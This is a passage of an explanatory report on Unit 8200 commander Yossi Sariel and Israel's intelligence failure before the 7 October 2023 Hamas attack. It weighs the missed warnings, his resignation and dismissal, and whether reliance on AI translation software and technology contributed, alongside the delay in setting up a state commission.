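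The army published its findings on those hours in February 2025. Intelligence officers and Southern Command had received at least five warning signs, including the SIM cards and suspicious movements of rockets. They explained away each one, mostly because similar signs had appeared before without an attack. Leaks from a recent cabinet meeting had suggested Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders, so officers also thought Hamas was preparing to defend itself. The signs did not trigger even the lowest level of intelligence alert, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*.

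Finkelman, who by then commanded Southern Command, had foreseen this mistake. In the July 2022 discussion of Jericho Wall, he concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only if it passed off its preparations as a drill or if Israel mistook Hamas's heightened readiness for fear of an Israeli attack. The journalist Ronen Bergman reported that Finkelman himself made both assumptions at 3 a.m. on 7 October.

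Secrecy made matters worse because officers did not tell the troops about the signs, fearing that any visible reaction might show Hamas how Israel was listening. Several of those consulted had seen only part of the information. Finkelman and Halevi decided against raising the alert level of the 671 soldiers stationed with the Gaza Division, 157 of whom died in the fighting. The investigators found a "rigid mindset" but no negligence. They concluded that the army could have improved its readiness without exposing its sources, and that one person who had seen all the information would probably have issued an alert.

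### What the unit was not listening to

The investigators also found that for years Unit 8200 had concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and, as a deliberate policy, had not actively tracked lower-ranking commanders and fighters. This gap mattered because knowledge of the attack spread beyond the leaders before it began, reaching dozens of Hamas members by Friday afternoon, hundreds by the evening and thousands overnight. One captured attacker said he had time to phone his family to say goodbye.

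After the invasion began, military intelligence still supplied no locations for the attackers, although thousands of their phones and radios were operating inside Israel for hours. "We were deaf and blind on both sides of October 7," the investigators wrote. Unit 8200 had also stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios the year before, according to an earlier New York Times report. Even a well-maintained alert model would have had little information to use if it depended on knowing who was getting ready.

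It is unclear how much of this policy was Sariel's. The investigators traced it back "years", which could mean that he inherited it, but he had been in command for more than two and a half years by the time of the attack. He wanted to collect data on everyone, but on 7 October nobody was following the phones of the men about to cross the border.

In June 2024, Channel 12 offered another possible explanation, reporting that critical computer systems at Unit 8200 had broken down on 6 October. It said staff repaired them only about 90 minutes before the attack, and that they were not fully working until after it had started. A former intelligence official told the station that working systems would very likely have delivered "dramatic information". Military censorship limited what Channel 12 could report. JNS's *Critical IDF intel systems were down on morning of Oct. 7* repeats its account without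 adding other evidence, so Channel 12 is the only source for the outage. The outage cannot have been total if Channel 12 and the army are right about the signs that did arrive that night.

### Exposure and resignation

Sariel kept his post through the first 11 months of the war. The Guardian revealed his name in April 2024, after his pseudonymous book led the newspaper to a private Google account in his own name, along with the account's unique ID and links to its maps. The slip was embarrassing because Unit 8200 uses this kind of trace to identify people.

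Sariel at first refused to accept blame for 7 October, saying his unit had supplied all the necessary intelligence. Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence, announced his departure in April 2024, and the commander of the Gaza Division resigned in June. But in July, Channel 12 reported that Sariel thought resigning would be "cowardice".

On 12 September he changed course and asked to hand over to a successor at a time of the army's choosing. In a letter to his subordinates, he accepted personal responsibility as commander and wrote, "On October 7 at 6:29 a.m. I did not fulfill my mission," giving the time the attack began. Fabian quotes the letter at length in *‘I did not fulfill my mission’*.

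Sariel still defended much of the unit's work. He wrote that in the "years, months, days and hours" before the attack it had produced and distributed detailed information on Hamas's plan and preparations, but that this information had failed to shatter the basic assumptions of the army and its intelligence services, "either within the unit or among our partners". He also admitted that the unit had not found the "intelligence gold" that would have revealed the hour of the attack (quoted in Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation, concedes intel lapses*).

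Much of this defence holds up. The army's records show that commanders outside the unit knew about Jericho Wall, and V's emails reached the division that needed them. His claim is weakest for the final "hours", when an urgent alert apparently sat unread in an inbox. Sariel had previously argued that his people supplied the intelligence and others failed to use it. With the words "within the unit", he accepted that his own people had shared the mistaken belief that Hamas would not attack.

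### After the army

Sariel left in early 2025, telling his soldiers in a farewell speech that he had failed on 7 October. His successor, known publicly only as Brigadier General "A", had reportedly never served in Unit 8200. The army had looked for an outsider, according to JNS's *IDF Brig. Gen. ‘A’ takes command of elite Unit 8200*.

The army punished him only after a committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman had reviewed its investigations and found some of them inadequate. On 23 November 2025 Zamir summoned the officers concerned. Sariel did not come, citing his schedule, so Zamir dismissed him from reserve duty by phone. Sariel replied that he had already taken responsibility and asked for forgiveness, and that he had not planned to continue in the reserves anyway (Ynetnews, *IDF ousts commanders over Oct. 7*).

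Haliva, Finkelman and the former commander of the Gaza Division received the same penalty. It had little practical effect because they had already resigned their posts, though The Jerusalem Post noted that it might make later public appointments harder to get. Zamir also ordered Amidror, who was already near the end of his service, out of the army. Binder, by then head of military intelligence, received a reprimand and kept his job.

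In February 2026 Sariel registered Alma Labs, a company that aims to make AI easier to use. By June he was marketing its products to Israeli government bodies, despite his dismissal from reserve duty. Globes broke the story, and The Yeshiva World's *EX-8200 CHIEF* (2026) summarised it in English. Sariel also joined the management of Decart, a technology start-up, that year.

His position at Decart angered Eyal Eshel, whose daughter Roni, a surveillance soldier, died at the Nahal Oz border post on 7 October. Soldiers in her role had also reported suspicious activity along the fence in the year before the attack, and their superiors had largely ignored them. In August 2026 Eshel wrote that in a just world Sariel would be "rotting in prison" after being demoted to private. He called Sariel's investigation of the unit's failure one of the most shameful in military intelligence, and asked why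 nobody was boycotting Decart.

Eshel also objected that Sariel would profit from the sale of a start-up on top of his army pension, and hoped lawyers working with the bereaved families could find grounds to prosecute him. Hours later he added that he had received many calls and messages since the morning, according to ערוץ 7's *אייל אשל במתקפה על מפקד 8200 לשעבר* (2026), and he ended by addressing Decart's employees.

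## Did reliance on technology contribute to the failure?

Eshel blames Sariel personally, while several former officers argue more broadly that faith in technology left Israel open to surprise. Their argument combines three claims: that Unit 8200 trusted AI to do the work of analysts, that Israel focused on intercepting signals and neglected human sources and knowledge of Arabic, and that the army trusted the border fence and its sensors to stop an attack.

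The role of technology is clearest at the border fence. Harding argues that military officials treated the fence as both a defence and a warning system, but Hamas got through it with explosives and bulldozers and disabled the surveillance with cheap drones. Jones and Pinfold (2025) report in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* that Hamas broke through in at least 60 places, and that the army had 32 battalions in the West Bank and only two around Gaza. Sariel had proposed a "smart border" in his book, but his unit was not responsible for defending the fence.

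Sariel was only partly responsible for the balance between signals intelligence and human sources. Israel Hayom estimated in November 2023 that Unit 8200 supplied about 80% of the intelligence gathered for all of Israel's agencies. But the Shin Bet and Unit 504, a separate part of military intelligence, were responsible for recruiting informers, and outsiders do not know whether either had sources in Gaza. Sariel did have a large say in how many Arabic speakers his unit employed.

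### The case against Sariel's approach

Sariel's critics describe a chain of causes. They say the unit cut Arabic specialists and relied more on software to process the communications it intercepted. They say the software got some of the meaning wrong, and commanders could not tell which findings came from software. They also say analysts who understood Hamas found it harder to reach those commanders. Most of the evidence comes from The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people, many of them anonymously. Only two or three of them support each link, and some may support more than one.

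Three people described the cut in Arabic specialists. The newspaper does not report how many posts were cut or whether they were on the Gaza desk. Losing linguists who listened to Syria, for example, would not have made Hamas's preparations harder to detect.

The evidence that software misread Arabic is more specific. Two former senior military leaders said an internal audit had found that some systems didn't understand key slang. Two people also described an audit, possibly the same one, in which a language program was less accurate than a human officer. Another person said the system could not distinguish a conversation about a real watermelon from one about a bomb. This person complained about the flood of useless results, asking, "do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" But if the unit had ignored the word, it would have missed the conversations about bombs.

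None of these people identified a call from before 7 October that software had misread. The publicly known warnings came from a captured plan, observed exercises and activated SIM cards, and some analysts understood them well. The unit had also stopped listening to Hamas's radios, so it did not have those conversations to translate. The recordings could still contain a misread call that nobody has noticed, but finding it would require Arabic speakers to listen to them again.

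Two former senior officials said that reports to commanders did not distinguish software's findings from people's. "Everything was treated as the same," one said, doubting that even the people who prepared the reports knew the difference. An analyst could open a finding to see the information behind it, but senior commanders could not judge how far to trust it. This is a serious flaw, but the reports were mainly daily lists of possible targets, so it probably did more harm to decisions about whom to bomb than to warnings of an attack. V's emails obviously came from a person, and the officer who received them dismissed them anyway.

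Two former senior military leaders said that the emphasis on technology had eroded the unit's "culture of warning", in which junior analysts could take an alarm directly to senior commanders, and that this was a significant reason for the surprise. They gave the example of an experienced analyst, probably V, who had uncovered Hamas's plans but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Jones and Pinfold repeat the claim about the culture of warning, but they quote The Washington Post for it, so they are not a second source.

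V's experience fits this account but does not show that technology was to blame. Career officers also dismissed the surveillance soldiers on the border, who served outside Unit 8200. In 1973, long before the army had AI, senior officers evidently ignored two reports by a lieutenant named Binyamin Siman-Tov, who argued that Egypt's exercises were cover for an assault. Days later, Egypt and Syria launched the surprise attack that began the Yom Kippur War.

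Some of the critics' suspicion, however, predated the attack. Two people told The Washington Post that former commanders had met during Sariel's tenure to discuss their worries about a "religious attitude toward AI" in the unit. Misztal, the American analyst whom the army briefed in 2021, recalled officers believing that with all their sensors "they had a very good picture of what was happening inside" Gaza. People who believe this are likely to be reassured when they detect nothing. In his book, Sariel encouraged the same mistake by assuming that the answer to nearly every question had already been collected.

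### What the new methods displaced

A better-supported argument concerns the pool, the shared database of Israeli intelligence. According to a Jerusalem Post columnist who had spent two years meeting the unit's leaders, the unit used to pick out important material and send it to the people who needed it. Once everything went into the pool, those people could search for it themselves. One former commander of the unit said the unit's head must still make sure that recipients understand the intelligence and act on it.

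Searching works well for someone who knows what to look for, but an officer who believes that Hamas is deterred has little reason to search for an invasion drill. The unit's September 2023 report on Hamas's training may be an example, since a junior officer in the Gaza Division came across it only after 12 days. Published accounts do not say where the officer found it, but somebody in the unit should have shown it to the division's commander.

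This problem can arise without AI, and Sariel inherited the pool. But he approved of the principle behind it, since he wanted intelligence to belong to everyone in the system. Harding reports a former Unit 8200 official's complaint that the unit had put new technology and contributions to the pool ahead of analysis.

After the 2006 war, military intelligence reorganised itself to supply troops with targets in real time, mainly against Hezbollah. Jones and Pinfold argue that this came at the expense of early warning. One intelligence officer recalled that the army knew about "every barrel of fuel" reaching Iraq and Syria but nothing about hundreds of Nukhba fighters coming out of Khan Yunis, a city in southern Gaza. If this is right, AI could have contributed to the failure even if it misread no messages, because building target lists took up people and attention. Jones and Pinfold also credit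 the same approach with helping Israel kill Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in September 2024.

The unit's own investigation reached a similar view of the new methods but largely cleared Sariel. Sariel had appointed Dani Harari, a respected commander, to lead it soon after the attack. As The Jerusalem Post's columnist understood the report, the unit had become addicted to sources that produced unprecedented amounts of information, and the decline began under Sariel's predecessors. "Having such a source makes you forget the traditional intelligence methods," a former commander of the unit said.

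Sariel chose the investigator, so the finding that others were responsible deserves some caution. But if the decline began under his predecessors, they benefit when the public blames his AI projects. Four of them met at his request on 8 October 2023 and disagreed about whether he was personally negligent or had inherited a flawed system.

### Numa and Milshtein in 2026

In July 2026 the critics gained the support of Roni Numa, a major general in the reserves whom Zamir had appointed to investigate the army's handling of Jericho Wall. According to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), Numa told an audience at the Palmach Museum that "very serious people" in the units had believed on 7 October that speech-to-text software could replace the soldiers who listen to intercepted calls. He said he was "very shocked" to learn this.

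Such a program could transcribe the word *batikh* perfectly without showing that the speaker meant a bomb. Numa similarly said that an Arabist understands the culture and can interpret what he hears. The belief Numa described closely resembles Sariel's forecast that machines could take over more than 80% of these analysts' tasks.

But Numa was describing what people believed, and his inquiry was still under way. In the quoted remarks he did not say that the units had replaced their listeners or that software had missed a warning, and he did not name Sariel. The article's summary goes further than he did, saying that reliance on technology "caused" the disaster. Numa also said that the army had failed to understand Hamas's plans for "nearly a decade", and Sariel had commanded Unit 8200 for less than three years of that time.

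In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026), a former military intelligence officer, identifies three patterns from 1973 that returned before 7 October: groupthink, contempt for the enemy, and confidence in technology over cultural understanding. That confidence in technology predates Unit 8200's experiments with data science by decades, so Sariel did not start it, though his enthusiasm for AI may have made it worse.

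### The case for blaming people's assumptions

Unit 8200's people found the plan, recognised the rehearsals and raised alarms. Their superiors had this information and still thought Hamas would not attack. None of the critics has described a program that forecast quiet in Gaza, but several generals forecast it themselves. In 2019 Halevi, then head of Southern Command, said Hamas was moving towards "an arrangement and calm". In 2022 Haliva, the head of military intelligence, said publicly that he expected the quiet after the May 2021 war to last five years. He added that he stood by this "not with a grain of salt", although it was his role to doubt.

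Jones and Pinfold trace the generals' view to politics. In their account, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu preferred to leave Hamas in control of Gaza while weakening the Palestinian Authority, its rival in the West Bank, because this kept Palestinian statehood off the agenda. The policy rested on the assumption that Israel could contain Hamas. Intelligence officers came to share it and held back information that might have challenged it. Netanyahu denies that he had such a strategy. Jones and Pinfold also found no evidence that anyone had told political leaders about Jericho Wall, and they call their conclusions partial until a state inquiry takes place.

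This explanation, unlike the technology argument, accounts for why officers in different organisations, using different kinds of evidence, all made the same mistake. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph told Milshtein that many people in military intelligence had warned of the danger in 1973, but that most of the directorate was wrong in 2023. He blamed "intolerable conformity" at the top of the military. Conformity could result from a weaker culture of warning, so his comparison does not entirely rule out the critics' account.

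Both explanations could also account for the decision to stop listening to Hamas's radios. An army that considered Hamas harmless would have seen little point in following its fighters' conversations. But Israel Hayom, which says commanders at all levels approved the decision, attributed it to pride, "the belief that we will know everything, always".

Hamas probably took advantage of both mistakes. Its members knew that Israel was listening, and Jones and Pinfold think Hamas deliberately said what the listeners expected to hear. In earlier fighting, Israel had tried to spare Gaza's mobile network so that it could keep eavesdropping. Collecting more calls would have given Hamas more chances to mislead Israel. A good linguist might have noticed something false in a conversation, and an informer might have revealed what Hamas was saying in private.

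The alert model raises a different problem for the critics because it was a technical tool. If it broke down under Sariel, as former officials say, the unit's mistake was to neglect technology. Critics could reply that he preferred exciting new systems to dull old ones. That would be a fair criticism of his management, but a different one from saying he relied too much on technology.

### Social and climate projects

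Some critics say Sariel was preoccupied with matters other than intelligence. In November 2023, an Israel Hayom column said he had been busy with projects on climate, helping the disadvantaged and other social issues, and had neglected to read material or question his staff. It also said he had appointed unsuitable people to sensitive posts, some of whom did not answer calls for a consultation in the hours before the attack.

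Harari's investigation cleared Sariel of both accusations, according to The Jerusalem Post, but this does not settle the matter because Sariel had appointed Harari. The column, however, cites no sources for the accusation and does not say how much time the projects took. Sariel's diary and the unit's phone records would be better evidence than either account. The accusation also does not fit well with the picture of a commander obsessed with AI, although both the projects and AI could have distracted him from his main job.

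### Sariel's own explanation

Sariel gave his account in February 2025, shortly before he left, at a meeting of about 600 commanders on the army's investigations. He invited them to read a 148-page report on his unit's mistakes, then criticised the inquiry for not asking how such a failure had reached the whole military. Yehoshua quotes him in *October 7 was not an accident* as calling the failure "a disease that spread through the military".

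Sariel's main example was that the army did not send tanks to the border or drones into the air on the night before the attack. According to him, the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar had identified these as the two things that would have deterred him. Sariel argued that if the army had sent them, Hamas would have cancelled the operation except for a single unit. He said the military had believed that the barrier and the intelligence units alone would keep Israel safe, and failed to see Hamas as an army.

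The argument has some force, because officers knew about the SIM cards that night and sending tanks did not require certainty about an attack. But nobody can know whether Sinwar would have kept to his conditions, and commanders would have been more likely to send the tanks if intelligence officers had warned them more forcefully. The argument also shifts attention from the work of Sariel's unit to other people's decisions. Sariel criticised reliance on the fence but, in Yehoshua's account, did not discuss AI or the cuts in Arabic specialists.

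### What the army's reviews found

The army's inquiries have not settled the dispute over technology's role. The investigators who reported in February 2025 criticised a "rigid mindset" and the policy of not tracking junior Hamas fighters. Both problems could have arisen without AI, though confidence in technology could have encouraged them.

In November 2025, Zamir summarised the findings of the 12 generals on the Turgeman committee, listing the underestimation of Hamas, flawed operational concepts, poor readiness, intelligence failures and weaknesses along the border. *IDF chief's handling of Oct. 7 commanders seen as performative* does not report that he singled out technology, though Sariel's approach could still fall under "intelligence failures". Defence Minister Israel Katz complained that the committee had not fully examined Jericho Wall and ordered a further review within 30 days.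 Zamir replied that an independent commission outside the army should conduct any further examination.

### The return to Arabic

In 2025, before this question was settled, Binder, the new head of military intelligence, ordered that all its personnel study Islam and that half of them learn Arabic by the end of 2026. The Jerusalem Post reported that the order covered technical staff, including Unit 8200's cyber specialists. The longer-term aim is for intelligence officers in every brigade and division to speak fluent Arabic. These are targets, and a course alone does not enable someone to recognise a coded threat in a phone call.

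The Japan Times described the wider plan as an effort to rely less on technology and to train people with a broad knowledge of dialects and radical Islamic doctrine. A senior officer told Army Radio that the directorate had not been "good enough in the areas of culture, language, and Islam", and expressed hope that studying them would teach soldiers to doubt.

The reform shows that the army's leaders now think it had too little of this knowledge, which supports one part of the critics' case. It does not show that the shortage caused the failure on 7 October. The army also had a newer reason to teach dialects, because its analysts were struggling to understand the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Some of the shortage also predates Sariel's command. About six years before the reform, to save money, the army closed a department that promoted Arabic in Israeli schools. It is now reopening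 the department.

### The missing state commission

As of early December 2026, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry into the attack. Yonatan (2026) reports in *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* that Netanyahu had repeatedly called for an investigation since October 2023 without setting one up. Netanyahu opposed an independent commission and wanted politicians to choose the members. In July 2026, his coalition's bill for a six-member committee passed its first reading while the opposition boycotted the vote (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*).

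Netanyahu's coalition lost its majority in the election of 27 October. On 25 November the new parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill to create a state commission, in the first of four votes needed to make it law. The bill would give the commission five members and a budget of seven million shekels, and require an interim report within a year of its establishment, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026). Transport Minister Miri Regev, an ally of Netanyahu, objected that the bill's supporters wanted to investigate "our brave and heroic soldiers".

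Gadi Eisenkot, the former chief of staff whose party proposed the bill, had promised a commission during the campaign. But Lubell (2026), in *Israel's Eisenkot faces deadline in bid to end Netanyahu era*, reports that he was still trying to form a government on 6 December, when he had to present one or ask for another two weeks. Even if parliament passes the bill quickly, the interim report may not appear until late 2027 or later. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports that critics of the government warn that evidence may disappear and testimony become confused in the meantime. The Shin Bet has already said it cannot retrieve the original recordings of one suspect's calls from the day of the attack.
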